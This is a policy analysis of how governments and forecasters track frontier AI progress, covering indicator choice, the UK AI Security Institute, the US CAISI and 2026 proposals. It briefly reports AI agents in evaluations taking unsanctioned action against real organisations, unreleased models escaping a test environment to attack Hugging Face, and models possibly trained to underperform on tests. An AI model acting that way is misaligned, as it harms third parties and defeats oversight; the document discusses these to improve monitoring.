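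This caution is easier to accept for policy than for the list itself, because a false trigger for a new regulation could be expensive, whereas a false trigger for a review of the list takes a few days of staff time. The caution also has a drawback: a body that doesn't know how the government would respond to a reading has to rank indicators by information gain or diagnosticity instead of decision value.

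Every change of indicator risks breaking the continuity of the record. In *Adaptive monitoring* (2009), the ecologists David Lindenmayer and Gene Likens proposed that monitoring programmes start from clear questions, a working model of the system and a sound statistical design. A programme can then change as its questions and methods change, provided it protects the integrity of the long-term record. For AI, this suggests keeping a small core of measurements fixed and re-ranking the rest. In the worked budget, a body whose estimate is 50% might keep paying 1 a year for C, even though C has no decision value at that point, so that the series is unbroken if the estimate falls again.

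The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how switching data series complicates interpretation. The group forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Between the start of 2026 and that spring, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Two reasons were that METR had evaluated new models and that the group had switched to the newer version of METR's time horizons. Finding out how much of the shift came from the new models would require adding them while keeping the old series. In August the group also made explicit that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which not all of its forecasters had assumed before.

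A monitoring body that replaces an indicator because its readings look wrong should keep the old one for a while alongside the new one. AI 2027 predicted that the public would pay much more attention to AI, and a survey has shown no such increase. The AI Futures Project calls this its biggest error, but says that AI does seem more prominent and wonders whether it should have picked a better measure. It may be right, and Pherson Associates warn that outdated indicators can lead analysts to discard new evidence. But if a body drops every measure that contradicts its impressions, it can no longer learn that those impressions are wrong.

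Fixed weights cause the opposite problem. Metaculus combines forecasts on several questions into an index of readiness for AGI, from −100 to 100. At a workshop to draft the index, each participant had ten points to distribute among questions about the world just before AGI. Participants looked for questions that complemented one another, and considered a question with a known answer a waste. But once forecasters become nearly certain of the answer to a question, that question keeps its weight and hardly moves the index. The index is still a fair summary, but its weights no longer show which questions are worth watching.

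### Two short lists

The AI Futures Project has re-ranked its indicators. It used to predict when the automated coder would arrive from time horizons alone, but nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether the trend will curve upwards. In August 2026 the group added two more measurements to extrapolate from, which it calls anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The other is the leading developer's revenue.

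The group gives uplift the most weight. The uplift an automated coder would bring is easier to estimate than its time horizon, and uplift seems to follow a simpler trend, but time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is also easy to track, but it is a less direct sign of coding ability and depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. (An uplift of 1 means no help at all.)

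months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift of an automated coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The answer is very sensitive to today's uplift:

| Uplift today | Origin of the figure | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR considers biased downwards | 44 |
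| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |

By contrast, raising the uplift of an automated coder from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. A monitoring body that relies on this forecast should therefore spend its money on measuring today's uplift, perhaps through randomised trials inside companies, as Cotra recommends.

The growth rate needs better data too. Anthropic's surveys appear to show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Because the surveys report different statistics, they do not yet establish the solid trend in uplift that one commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said would be "significantly better than the METR trend".

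All three anchors give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and the same model converts each anchor into a date. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, except that Eli Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model, and it admits it may have been unconsciously biased. Its forecasters have a respectable record. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 in the survey of forecasts for 2025, though one of his worst errors was expecting faster progress on RE-Bench than occurred.

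*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends the other list, a dashboard of leading indicators. The dashboard would start with the figures on computing power, electricity and training costs that Epoch AI already collects. It would add AI's contribution to AI research, companies' test results measured against their own risk thresholds and, where possible, the use of autonomous agents in critical work. The review links indicators to disputed questions but does not weight the dashboard's items or estimate their costs. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and researchers directed and checked it.

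The review describes several rival positions. "Scaling maximalists" think that present methods are enough and that AI will soon speed up its own development. Sceptics of present methods expect them to reach a limit. Economic sceptics accept that technical progress may be fast but expect the economy to change slowly. The table is a rough judgement of how much each list could help decide between these views.

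| Indicator | List | What it could help to decide | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | AI Futures Project | Whether present methods are reaching a limit | Both sides expect test results to keep improving |
| Coding uplift | AI Futures Project | Whether AI is taking over engineering work | Most figures are staff estimates |
| Revenue | AI Futures Project | Whether AI is spreading quickly through the economy | Prices and margins also affect it |
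| Compute, electricity and training costs | Dashboard | Little until growth slows | Rival views expect similar growth for now |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Dashboard | Whether people still do most of the research | More automation need not mean faster progress |
| Results against risk thresholds | Dashboard | Whether AI can carry out dangerous tasks or only describe them | Companies set the thresholds and report the results |
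| Agents in critical work | Dashboard | Whether organisations trust AI with important tasks | Slow adoption at first fits both fast and slow accounts |

Compute trends are a reliable indicator with little diagnosticity. The review rates them as a highly robust signal, meaning consistent and independent. Sceptics of the present methods doubt what new data centres will achieve, but they don't dispute that companies are building them. The review suggests watching whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem, which would test that doubt directly.

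Economic indicators may take years to distinguish between the rival views. Flat productivity is consistent both with a technology that spreads slowly and with the early years of one that later transforms the economy, as electricity did. Revenue should respond sooner, which is a good reason to add it to the dashboard.

The AI Futures Project's list is better suited to predicting one date than to predicting what would follow, because a gradual acceleration, a sudden one and a long delay at some remaining bottleneck could all begin with the same uplift and revenue. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, notes that they are not tracking AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If AI matches engineers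 but still chooses experiments badly, people will remain a bottleneck, so tracking research taste would be a sensible use of a small exploration budget.

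## Government measurement: the 2021 proposal and the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Futures Project and RAND could choose indicators without collecting all the data themselves. A government that wants regular readings also has to decide who takes them, who pays and what access to ask for. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed that governments do much of this work in-house. Two years later the British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), the largest body of this kind.

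### What the 2021 proposal would measure

In 2021 governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered slow and irregular. They pointed out that governments use regular figures such as inflation to manage the economy, and that AI research already produced plenty of public data. A government that had followed the data could have seen face recognition and fake video improving well before companies deployed them widely.

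Whittlestone and Clark preferred a team inside government because it would work closely with the officials who needed its results. The team could reuse its data and tools when the questions changed, and could advise other departments. Outside researchers could still do much of the technical work, but the government would set the objectives and keep the core datasets. If governments did none of this, Whittlestone and Clark expected companies to fund measurement that served their own commercial interests.

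Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty, a definition close to information gain. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time. They propose monitoring both AI products already in use and new capabilities.

Their main example for products is bias. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later an American standards agency tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such audits continuously rather than occasionally.

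Under the 2021 proposal, governments would monitor new capabilities by tracking publications, benchmark scores, computing power, datasets and funding. Some of these indicators are more useful in pairs. If a field attracts many papers but its benchmark scores barely improve, it may need targeted funding to get past an obstacle. If scores are rising quickly in a field with few papers, extra funding may produce more progress there than elsewhere.

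Governments could also use the results to check whether products obey the law, publish rankings that push companies to compete on fairness, compare countries, and get early warning of risks. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy problem:

| Policy problem | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| Harmful bias | Find out whom existing datasets leave out, and fund new data to fill the gaps |
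| National competitiveness | Compare countries' publications and technical results |
| Progress in important areas, such as industrial robots | Hold competitions |
| Commercial growth | Fund better ways to assess AI in valuable fields |
| Changes in people's jobs | Track the use of AI for particular tasks |
| Harm from AI | Keep a national record of incidents |
| Spread of AI through the economy | Count the systems in use in each sector |
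| Whom to regulate | Track who controls talent, computing power and data |

The 2021 proposal starts with policy problems to avoid creating a government measurement body whose results don't feed into any decision. The worked budget showed why that would be a waste. But a policy problem is less specific than a decision with known losses, and the proposal doesn't rank its eight projects or estimate their cost.

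The 2021 proposal includes a warning about using competitions as indicators. Amazon held a yearly competition from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves. As Whittlestone and Clark understood it, Amazon stopped because progress had been slower than it hoped. A competition can therefore fail as an indicator because it is too hard. Robot trials are also expensive to repeat because they need a physical site and the hardware breaks.

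### Which parts have aged

The proposal's example benchmarks have not lasted well. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, could measure little further progress by the time the proposal appeared, because language models had passed its human baseline in early 2021. ImageNet tests whether a system can label photographs, and Whittlestone and Clark noted that researchers were already making harder versions of it. Neither benchmark is mentioned in the titles or summaries of the posts that AISI published between 2024 and 2026.

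Most of the pilot projects don't depend on these benchmarks. A record of incidents, a count of systems in use or a company's share of computing power has no maximum score. Comparing scores on a standard test and a harder variant is also still useful, because the gap between them shows how well a skill carries over to unfamiliar cases. This works with any such pair of tests until the harder one saturates too.

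The proposal's position on access is more dated. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say that governments would examine what is commercially available and seek no information that an ordinary customer couldn't get. That access was enough to audit face recognition products, but it is not enough to find out how far companies have automated their own research.

### AISI's mandate, money and access

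The British government founded the institute in November 2023 to give itself a technical understanding of advanced AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality. It adds that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been the first problem on Whittlestone and Clark's list of pilots. Ministers thus did part of the ranking themselves by ruling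 out some indicators before anyone could compare their value.

According to a column in Mint, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, and the government gave it £240 million in 2025. The two sums would be consistent if the £240 million is meant to last between three and four years. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions another £500 million in the latest Budget, but that sum covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as tests of frontier AI.

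AISI's £66 million budget can pay for a lot of testing. Running ARC-AGI-3 with both harnesses cost about $45,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so testing 30 models at that price would cost less than $1.4 million. Specialists' time and early access to models are probably harder for AISI to obtain than money for benchmark runs.

AISI has no statutory power and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out. This has often worked, and AISI has tested several models before their release and got early access to Anthropic's Mythos. But in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Before the 2024 election, a House of Commons committee had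 worried about companies withholding access, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

### What AISI reports

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests in areas that matter for national security and public safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main findings:

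| Area | Measure | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% in 2023 | About 50% |
| Software engineering | Success on hour-long tasks | Under 5% two years before | Over 40% |
| Safeguards | Time AISI's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules | Minutes | Several hours |
| Biology and chemistry | Scientific knowledge tests | Not given | Better than researchers with PhDs |

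The first two measures still had plenty of room to rise in 2025. None of the four directly measures how much companies use AI to build AI, although software engineering is a large part of that work. The department also says the report isn't intended to make policy recommendations, so the report aims at information gain, and officials elsewhere have to work out which decisions the results should affect.

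AISI's other work covers a wider range of indicators. In 2026 it studied what tasks people give AI agents by analysing 177,000 tools that the agents use. It also attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally to find weaknesses in them. These attacks resemble the staged sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues proposed, and suggest that a public body can run such tests without a new law if companies cooperate.

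### How AISI chooses what to test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the clearest public account of its priorities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). AISI's "general heuristic" was to focus on the critical risks with the greatest potential for harm. It also preferred areas where a government has special expertise and areas that others were not already covering.

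These are sensible criteria, but they don't produce a ranking. Potential harm is only one part of decision value, and the account doesn't cover how AISI weighs a severe risk that others already test against a milder one that nobody tests. AISI doesn't seem to have published a ranking of indicators or a method for producing one.

AISI was more explicit about how it chose models. It concentrated on systems likely to match or exceed the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this could miss other dangerous systems. It also described a more ambitious plan to test again when a model sets a new record during training, when a company adds tools or retrains a model after release, and when outsiders find ways to get more out of existing models.

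AISI was also piloting three tiers of testing. The first is automatic, covers many areas and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If it gives worrying or surprising results, AISI spends another week or two on the second tier, in which staff try to draw out more of the model's abilities and examine individual successes and failures. The third tier can take several weeks and may include trials with human participants.

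This is a conditional plan of the kind Krause and Guestrin describe. In an invented example, a quick test takes 1 unit of effort and a thorough one takes 10. Testing 20 models thoroughly would take 200 units. Testing all 20 quickly, then thoroughly testing the five that look worrying, would take 70. But if the quick test flags 80% of the dangerous models, and the thorough test detects 90% of the dangerous models that reach it, the sequence detects only 72% of them, because the models the quick test misses never get the thorough test. AISI says a key open question is how far a lower tier can stand in for a higher one.

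AISI also planned to set capability thresholds that should trigger particular actions, and to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. This would bring it much closer to measuring decision value. If AISI published each threshold together with the government's planned response, outsiders could estimate a test's decision value.

One of AISI's newer tools rations resources explicitly. According to AISI, it keeps running an evaluation where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. The tool helps evaluators decide how many times to run a test, but not whether to spend the money on a different indicator.

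AISI may have good reasons for keeping some of its method secret. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI would not disclose detailed results and methods, to prevent manipulation. The risk of manipulation is a strong argument against publishing test questions but a weaker one against publishing priorities. Knowing that AISI ranks biology above persuasion wouldn't help a company's model pass either test. It might encourage the company to work on biological safeguards, which AISI would presumably welcome.

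Any ranking would also have to include the cost of containing the models during tests. For tests of dangerous abilities, running the model may be a small part of the total cost. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, and improved the security of its test environment.

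### The letter of November 2026

On October 12, 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. AISI says the post gives its view of which technical practices frontier companies most urgently need and how AISI will help develop them. Developing practices goes beyond measurement, but it could also provide new indicators, since a monitoring body can check whether companies follow an agreed practice.

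Seven weeks later the government published a letter from AISI briefing Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks. AISI wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

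AISI warned that signs of recursive self-improvement may become available only once it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a Politico article. This bears directly on the choice of indicators, but a summary of a summary may have lost some of the exact wording, which matters here. The idea is still plausible, as Toner and colleagues also expected little data on the most advanced stages of automation until shortly before it was complete.

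If the warning is right, the absence of signs is hardly reassuring, because a government would see none whether self-improvement were years away or about to start.

### What a late alarm is worth

The worked budget assumed that preparing after an alarm prevents all of the damage from fast automation. Suppose that it prevents only a share *f*, because the alarm comes late, while preparing in advance still prevents everything. Indicator A raises an alarm in 18% of all futures that are also fast, and each of these now keeps a loss of 100 × (1 − f). The expected loss if the government waits for A is therefore:

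5.4 + 18 × (1 − f)

Preparing straight away costs 10. The value of A is the amount by which waiting for it beats that.

| Damage that preparing after an alarm still prevents | Expected loss if the government waits for A | Value of A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 10.8 | 0 |

A becomes worthless once slightly more than a quarter of the damage would occur despite a late response, even though A is as accurate as before. The government should then prepare without waiting for A.

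The result is different if the government thinks fast automation has only a 5% chance. Preparing in advance is then too expensive, so a late alarm can still be better than none. But lateness changes the order of the indicators:

| Indicator | Value if preparing after an alarm prevents all the damage | Value if it prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.15 | 0 |
| B | 2.20 | 0.45 |
| C | 2.06 | 0.81 |

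C rises from last to first because it rarely raises a false alarm. When the response comes late, each correct alarm prevents less damage, while each false alarm does as much harm as before. A body that expects its alarms to come late should therefore put more weight on avoiding false ones.

It should also look for indicators that may change earlier, such as how a company divides its computing power, and for measures of readiness, such as how often staged sabotage is caught.

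However, a sign that appears after self-improvement has begun may still come early enough. If the process takes two years to become dangerous, a sign in the second month leaves plenty of time to respond, but if it takes three months, reporting delays could determine whether there is time at all. If companies report every quarter, a change just after one report stays hidden for 13 weeks. An outside check as long as METR's at Anthropic would take another 11, so ministers would wait 24 weeks for a verified reading. This could fall to a few weeks if companies reported large changes immediately and evaluators already worked inside them.

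### Should the law guarantee access?

On November 18, twelve days before the government published AISI's letter, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended new powers. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's protections, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting, and controls on how companies use their models internally.

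Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a regulator separate from AISI would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and large changes to a system would trigger a new assessment.

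The government has so far mostly asked companies to cooperate. In a statement after the letter, Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but didn't mention a power to compel access.

The best reason for such a power is that voluntary access can fail when a government needs it most. A company may decline to share a model because it is unusually capable, because its safeguards are weak, or because the launch is close. If an unusually capable model is withheld, the remaining results make progress look slower than it is, and no statistical correction can supply the results of a model that nobody outside the company has tested. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, similarly argues in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The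 committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

Opponents can reply that AISI depends on companies' goodwill as well as access. Its staff often need a company's engineers to explain a system or switch off its safeguards, and a company that fears a regulator may provide only the legal minimum. Some participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop had the same concern about strict reporting duties. The committee's separate regulator would only partly help, because companies would know that AISI's findings could lead to a ban.

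It may also be too early to write the rules. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that safety standards and the understanding of risks are still developing, so people disagree about whether to create a frontier regulator soon. AISI itself wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. This is a serious objection to basing a ban on test results, but a weak one to a right of access, because evaluators need more models to study while the science is immature.

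The hardest problem is probably that British law has limited reach. A company has a reason to accept British conditions if it wants to sell a model in Britain, but if it keeps its best model for its own researchers in California, it loses nothing in Britain by hiding it, unless the law also threatens its other products. Yet these internal models would give the earliest signs of automated research. A British access law would therefore work best alongside similar rules in the United States, and Burnham's plan to seek a G20 agreement in 2027 that includes independent checks may matter as much as a domestic law.

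On balance, a narrow and rarely used power to compel access to models looks better than relying on goodwill alone. AISI could continue to work through voluntary agreements, and the government could use the power when a company refuses. The law should leave the choice of tests to AISI because benchmarks go out of date. A list written into law in 2021 might well have included SuperGLUE, which is now too easy to measure progress in frontier models.

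## Proposals for monitoring in the United States

Most frontier AI companies are American, so a US monitoring body could reach unreleased models that a British law can't. The federal government already has a centre that tests AI systems, but the centre receives about $10 million a year and has no power to demand data. Several proposals from 2026 would give it more money, better data or both.

### The federal centre's job and budget

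The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most of the proposals use. NIST's web page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change follows a September 2026 executive order that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

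According to NIST, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses American and foreign systems. Its tests focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its listed tasks do not include forecasting AI progress or tracking how far companies have automated their own research.

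Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, doesn't seem to fill the gap. According to the July edition of Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order strengthens the government's cyber defences, directs prosecutors towards criminal misuse of AI, and lets developers give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The scheme is voluntary and covers only models above a classified threshold for cyber capability. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the benchmarks. These agencies have to consult others, but CAISI isn't among those in charge.

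CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year. The House science committee advanced it in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expects CAISI to need closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank known as IFP, proposes at least $84 million and has recommended a staff of 184. That comes to about $457,000 per person, including all other costs. At the same rate, the four budgets would pay for these numbers of people:

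| Yearly budget | Origin | Staff at IFP's rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $20 million | Bill in the House | 44 |
| $84 million | IFP's minimum | 184 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate | 219 |

Repeating METR's assessment at five companies twice a year would take about five people, which is about a quarter of the staff in the first row but only 3% in the third. CAISI could therefore check a few companies' figures now, but it would have to give up a lot of testing to do so.

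### When nobody has to listen

CAISI's lack of influence may be a bigger problem than its budget. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public access, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI apparently tested the technology days before the decision but that its results apparently had little influence. If so, the tests had little decision value in this case, however accurate they were. Transformer also notes that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

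CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Its new head lost the job within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. On November 8, it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The same article cites two unnamed former officials who said CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

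In the worked budget, suppose officials suppress half of indicator A's alarms at random. Out of 1,000 futures, the minister then hears no alarm in 110 where automation is fast and 720 where it is slow. The chance of fast automation when there is no alarm is therefore 13%, above the 10% threshold for preparing. A minister who knows about the suppression will prepare with or without an alarm, so A is worth nothing. A minister who doesn't know will wait whenever there is no alarm, and the average loss will be 12.7, compared with 10 for a government that never bought A. The indicator keeps some of its value only if officials suppress fewer than about a third of the alarms.

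Publishing reports is a partial defence, because outsiders can notice when a report is missing. But CAISI has stopped publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

### IFP's thresholds

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP replied that year with the most detailed American proposal on automated AI research, a set of 23 measures that would cost relatively little if the danger turned out to be small.

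IFP proposes an if-then plan for "pacing". CAISI would consult companies and independent testers, then write guidelines that define unacceptable risks from automated research. If an AI system crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging companies to move staff and computing power away from the riskiest automated research. Companies could use these resources for safety research, for defences against AI-enabled attacks, or to make existing AI more widely available. IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the plan yet. It sees the main value in working out a response in advance.

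This is closer to a decision-value calculation than anything Chan and colleagues or Toner and colleagues proposed, because it connects a reading to a response. However, IFP offers its thresholds only as illustrations, with no numbers:

| Illustrative threshold | Likely timing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores improve faster than a set rate | Early | The rate is hard to measure |
| AI finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system | Late | Attackers may soon be able to use it |
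| Someone uses AI to make an effective biological weapon for less than a set investment | Very late | A full demonstration would be dangerous |
| Misbehaving AI causes more than a set amount of harm | After the harm | Someone has to estimate the harm |

The last three thresholds would rarely raise a false alarm, which is a strength when alarms come late, as the calculation for indicator C showed. But by then, shifting resources might prevent little of the damage. Only the first threshold is a leading indicator of faster progress, and current measurements are hardly precise enough for it. METR's margin of error for the acceleration at Anthropic was too wide to tell whether the company had crossed a threshold of 2. The result also depends on the choice of data. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest a faster trend since the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed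 no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

Companies could also game a badly worded threshold. Suppose a gain of 10 points from one model to the next triggers action, and a company improves by 24 points in a year. The company could stay below the threshold by releasing three models that gain 8 points each instead of two that gain 12 each. A threshold for the gain per year would prevent this, though the company could still train its models to do badly on the chosen test or leave its best model out of the results.

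### Voluntary data for a consequential threshold

IFP sorts the information it wants into five categories: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, the abilities needed for AI research, each company's use of automation, risk management and incidents, and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Much of the list comes from Toner and colleagues. IFP makes a useful addition, the share of experimental computing power that goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. This could help show whether AI is beginning to choose what to study, which the AI Futures Project doesn't track.

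IFP generally prefers publication to confidential reports. It argues that leading companies in the United States and China already know most of the industry-wide technical facts, so publishing them would reveal little. It also argues that the public interest in company-level figures on automation outweighs their commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

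But IFP doesn't want the law to require these figures. It would limit legal requirements to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour. This weakens its thresholds. A company that publishes its rate of progress voluntarily can stop when the rate approaches the level at which the government might ask it to move resources, so the data would be most likely to be missing when the government most needed it.

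Two of IFP's other measures would reduce the problem. CAISI would place staff inside frontier companies, and a public-private consortium would develop ways to verify how companies use their chips. Power meters, for example, might distinguish training from running finished models, since training tends to use more power and to produce large, coordinated peaks. These readings would give CAISI an independent check on a company's account of how it divides its compute. It is still uncertain whether the method would work against a company that disguised its training runs.

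Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of a data centre's workloads and compare the results with the company's records. If a company misreports a share *m* of its workloads and inspectors rerun *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − m)^n

Rerunning a sample of 60 workloads gives a 95% chance of catching a company that misreports 5% of its workloads, but only a 45% chance if it misreports 1%. These figures assume that the company provides the full list to sample from and that a rerun always exposes a false record. Verification is therefore a promising investment but can't yet replace cooperation. IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verification.

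### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes making CAISI a permanent institution with more money and faster hiring, though it doesn't specify a sum. CAISI's priority would be to understand progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI admits that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure this, so it asks CAISI to urgently develop indicators with companies and academics. Companies would share their measurements with CAISI, and certified outside assessors would check them periodically.

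The blueprint would also require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had enough staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. The company would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty.

The deadline protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it weakens monitoring as AI progress speeds up. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month. If faster progress raises submissions from two a month to four, half of the models will reach the public without a completed evaluation. A better rule would let companies release on time but still require CAISI to finish the evaluation and publish it later, so that the record stays complete.

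The plan's periodic assessments are more useful than its pre-release evaluations for tracking automated research, because a model that a company keeps for its own researchers may never undergo a pre-release evaluation. OpenAI recognises this and wants the assessments to cover highly capable internal models. Its proposal for incident reports is narrower and refers to incidents "involving deployed models". If that means models released to customers, the proposal could exclude incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed a month later, in which unreleased models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

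OpenAI has an interest in rules that leave release decisions to developers and replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal law. But the blueprint would also subject the company to annual audits and enforceable penalties, so it goes beyond self-regulation.

### Bills and the Super Intelligence Force

Two bills described by IFP would make companies report on unreleased models. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, a developer would have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. House Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

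The AI Incident Reporting Act would go further on automated research. It would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. This is a rare attempt to write an indicator of AI research automation into law, but its usefulness depends on how "materially" is interpreted. Anthropic already says that AI has made its research significantly faster. If every new frontier model meets the definition, the reports will carry almost no information. The bill would be more useful if companies also had to report a number, such as the share of research tasks that the model leads.

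| Proposal | What it would collect | Source of the data | What a reading would lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Five categories, including companies' use of automation | Mostly voluntary publication, plus CAISI staff in companies | The government considers encouraging a shift of resources |
| OpenAI | Progress towards self-improvement, with indicators still to be developed | Companies' measurements, checked by certified assessors | Advice to policymakers, with no power to block a release |
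| FRONTIER Act | Risks from internal use, and critical incidents | Mandatory reports | No fixed response in the reporting duties |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Internal models that can speed up AI research | Mandatory reports | No fixed response in the duty that IFP describes |

A broader draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Opposition to that suspension had stalled the bill by August, according to the August edition of Mondaq's *AI* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. At the end of September the leading companies signed a voluntary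 safety accord with the president instead.

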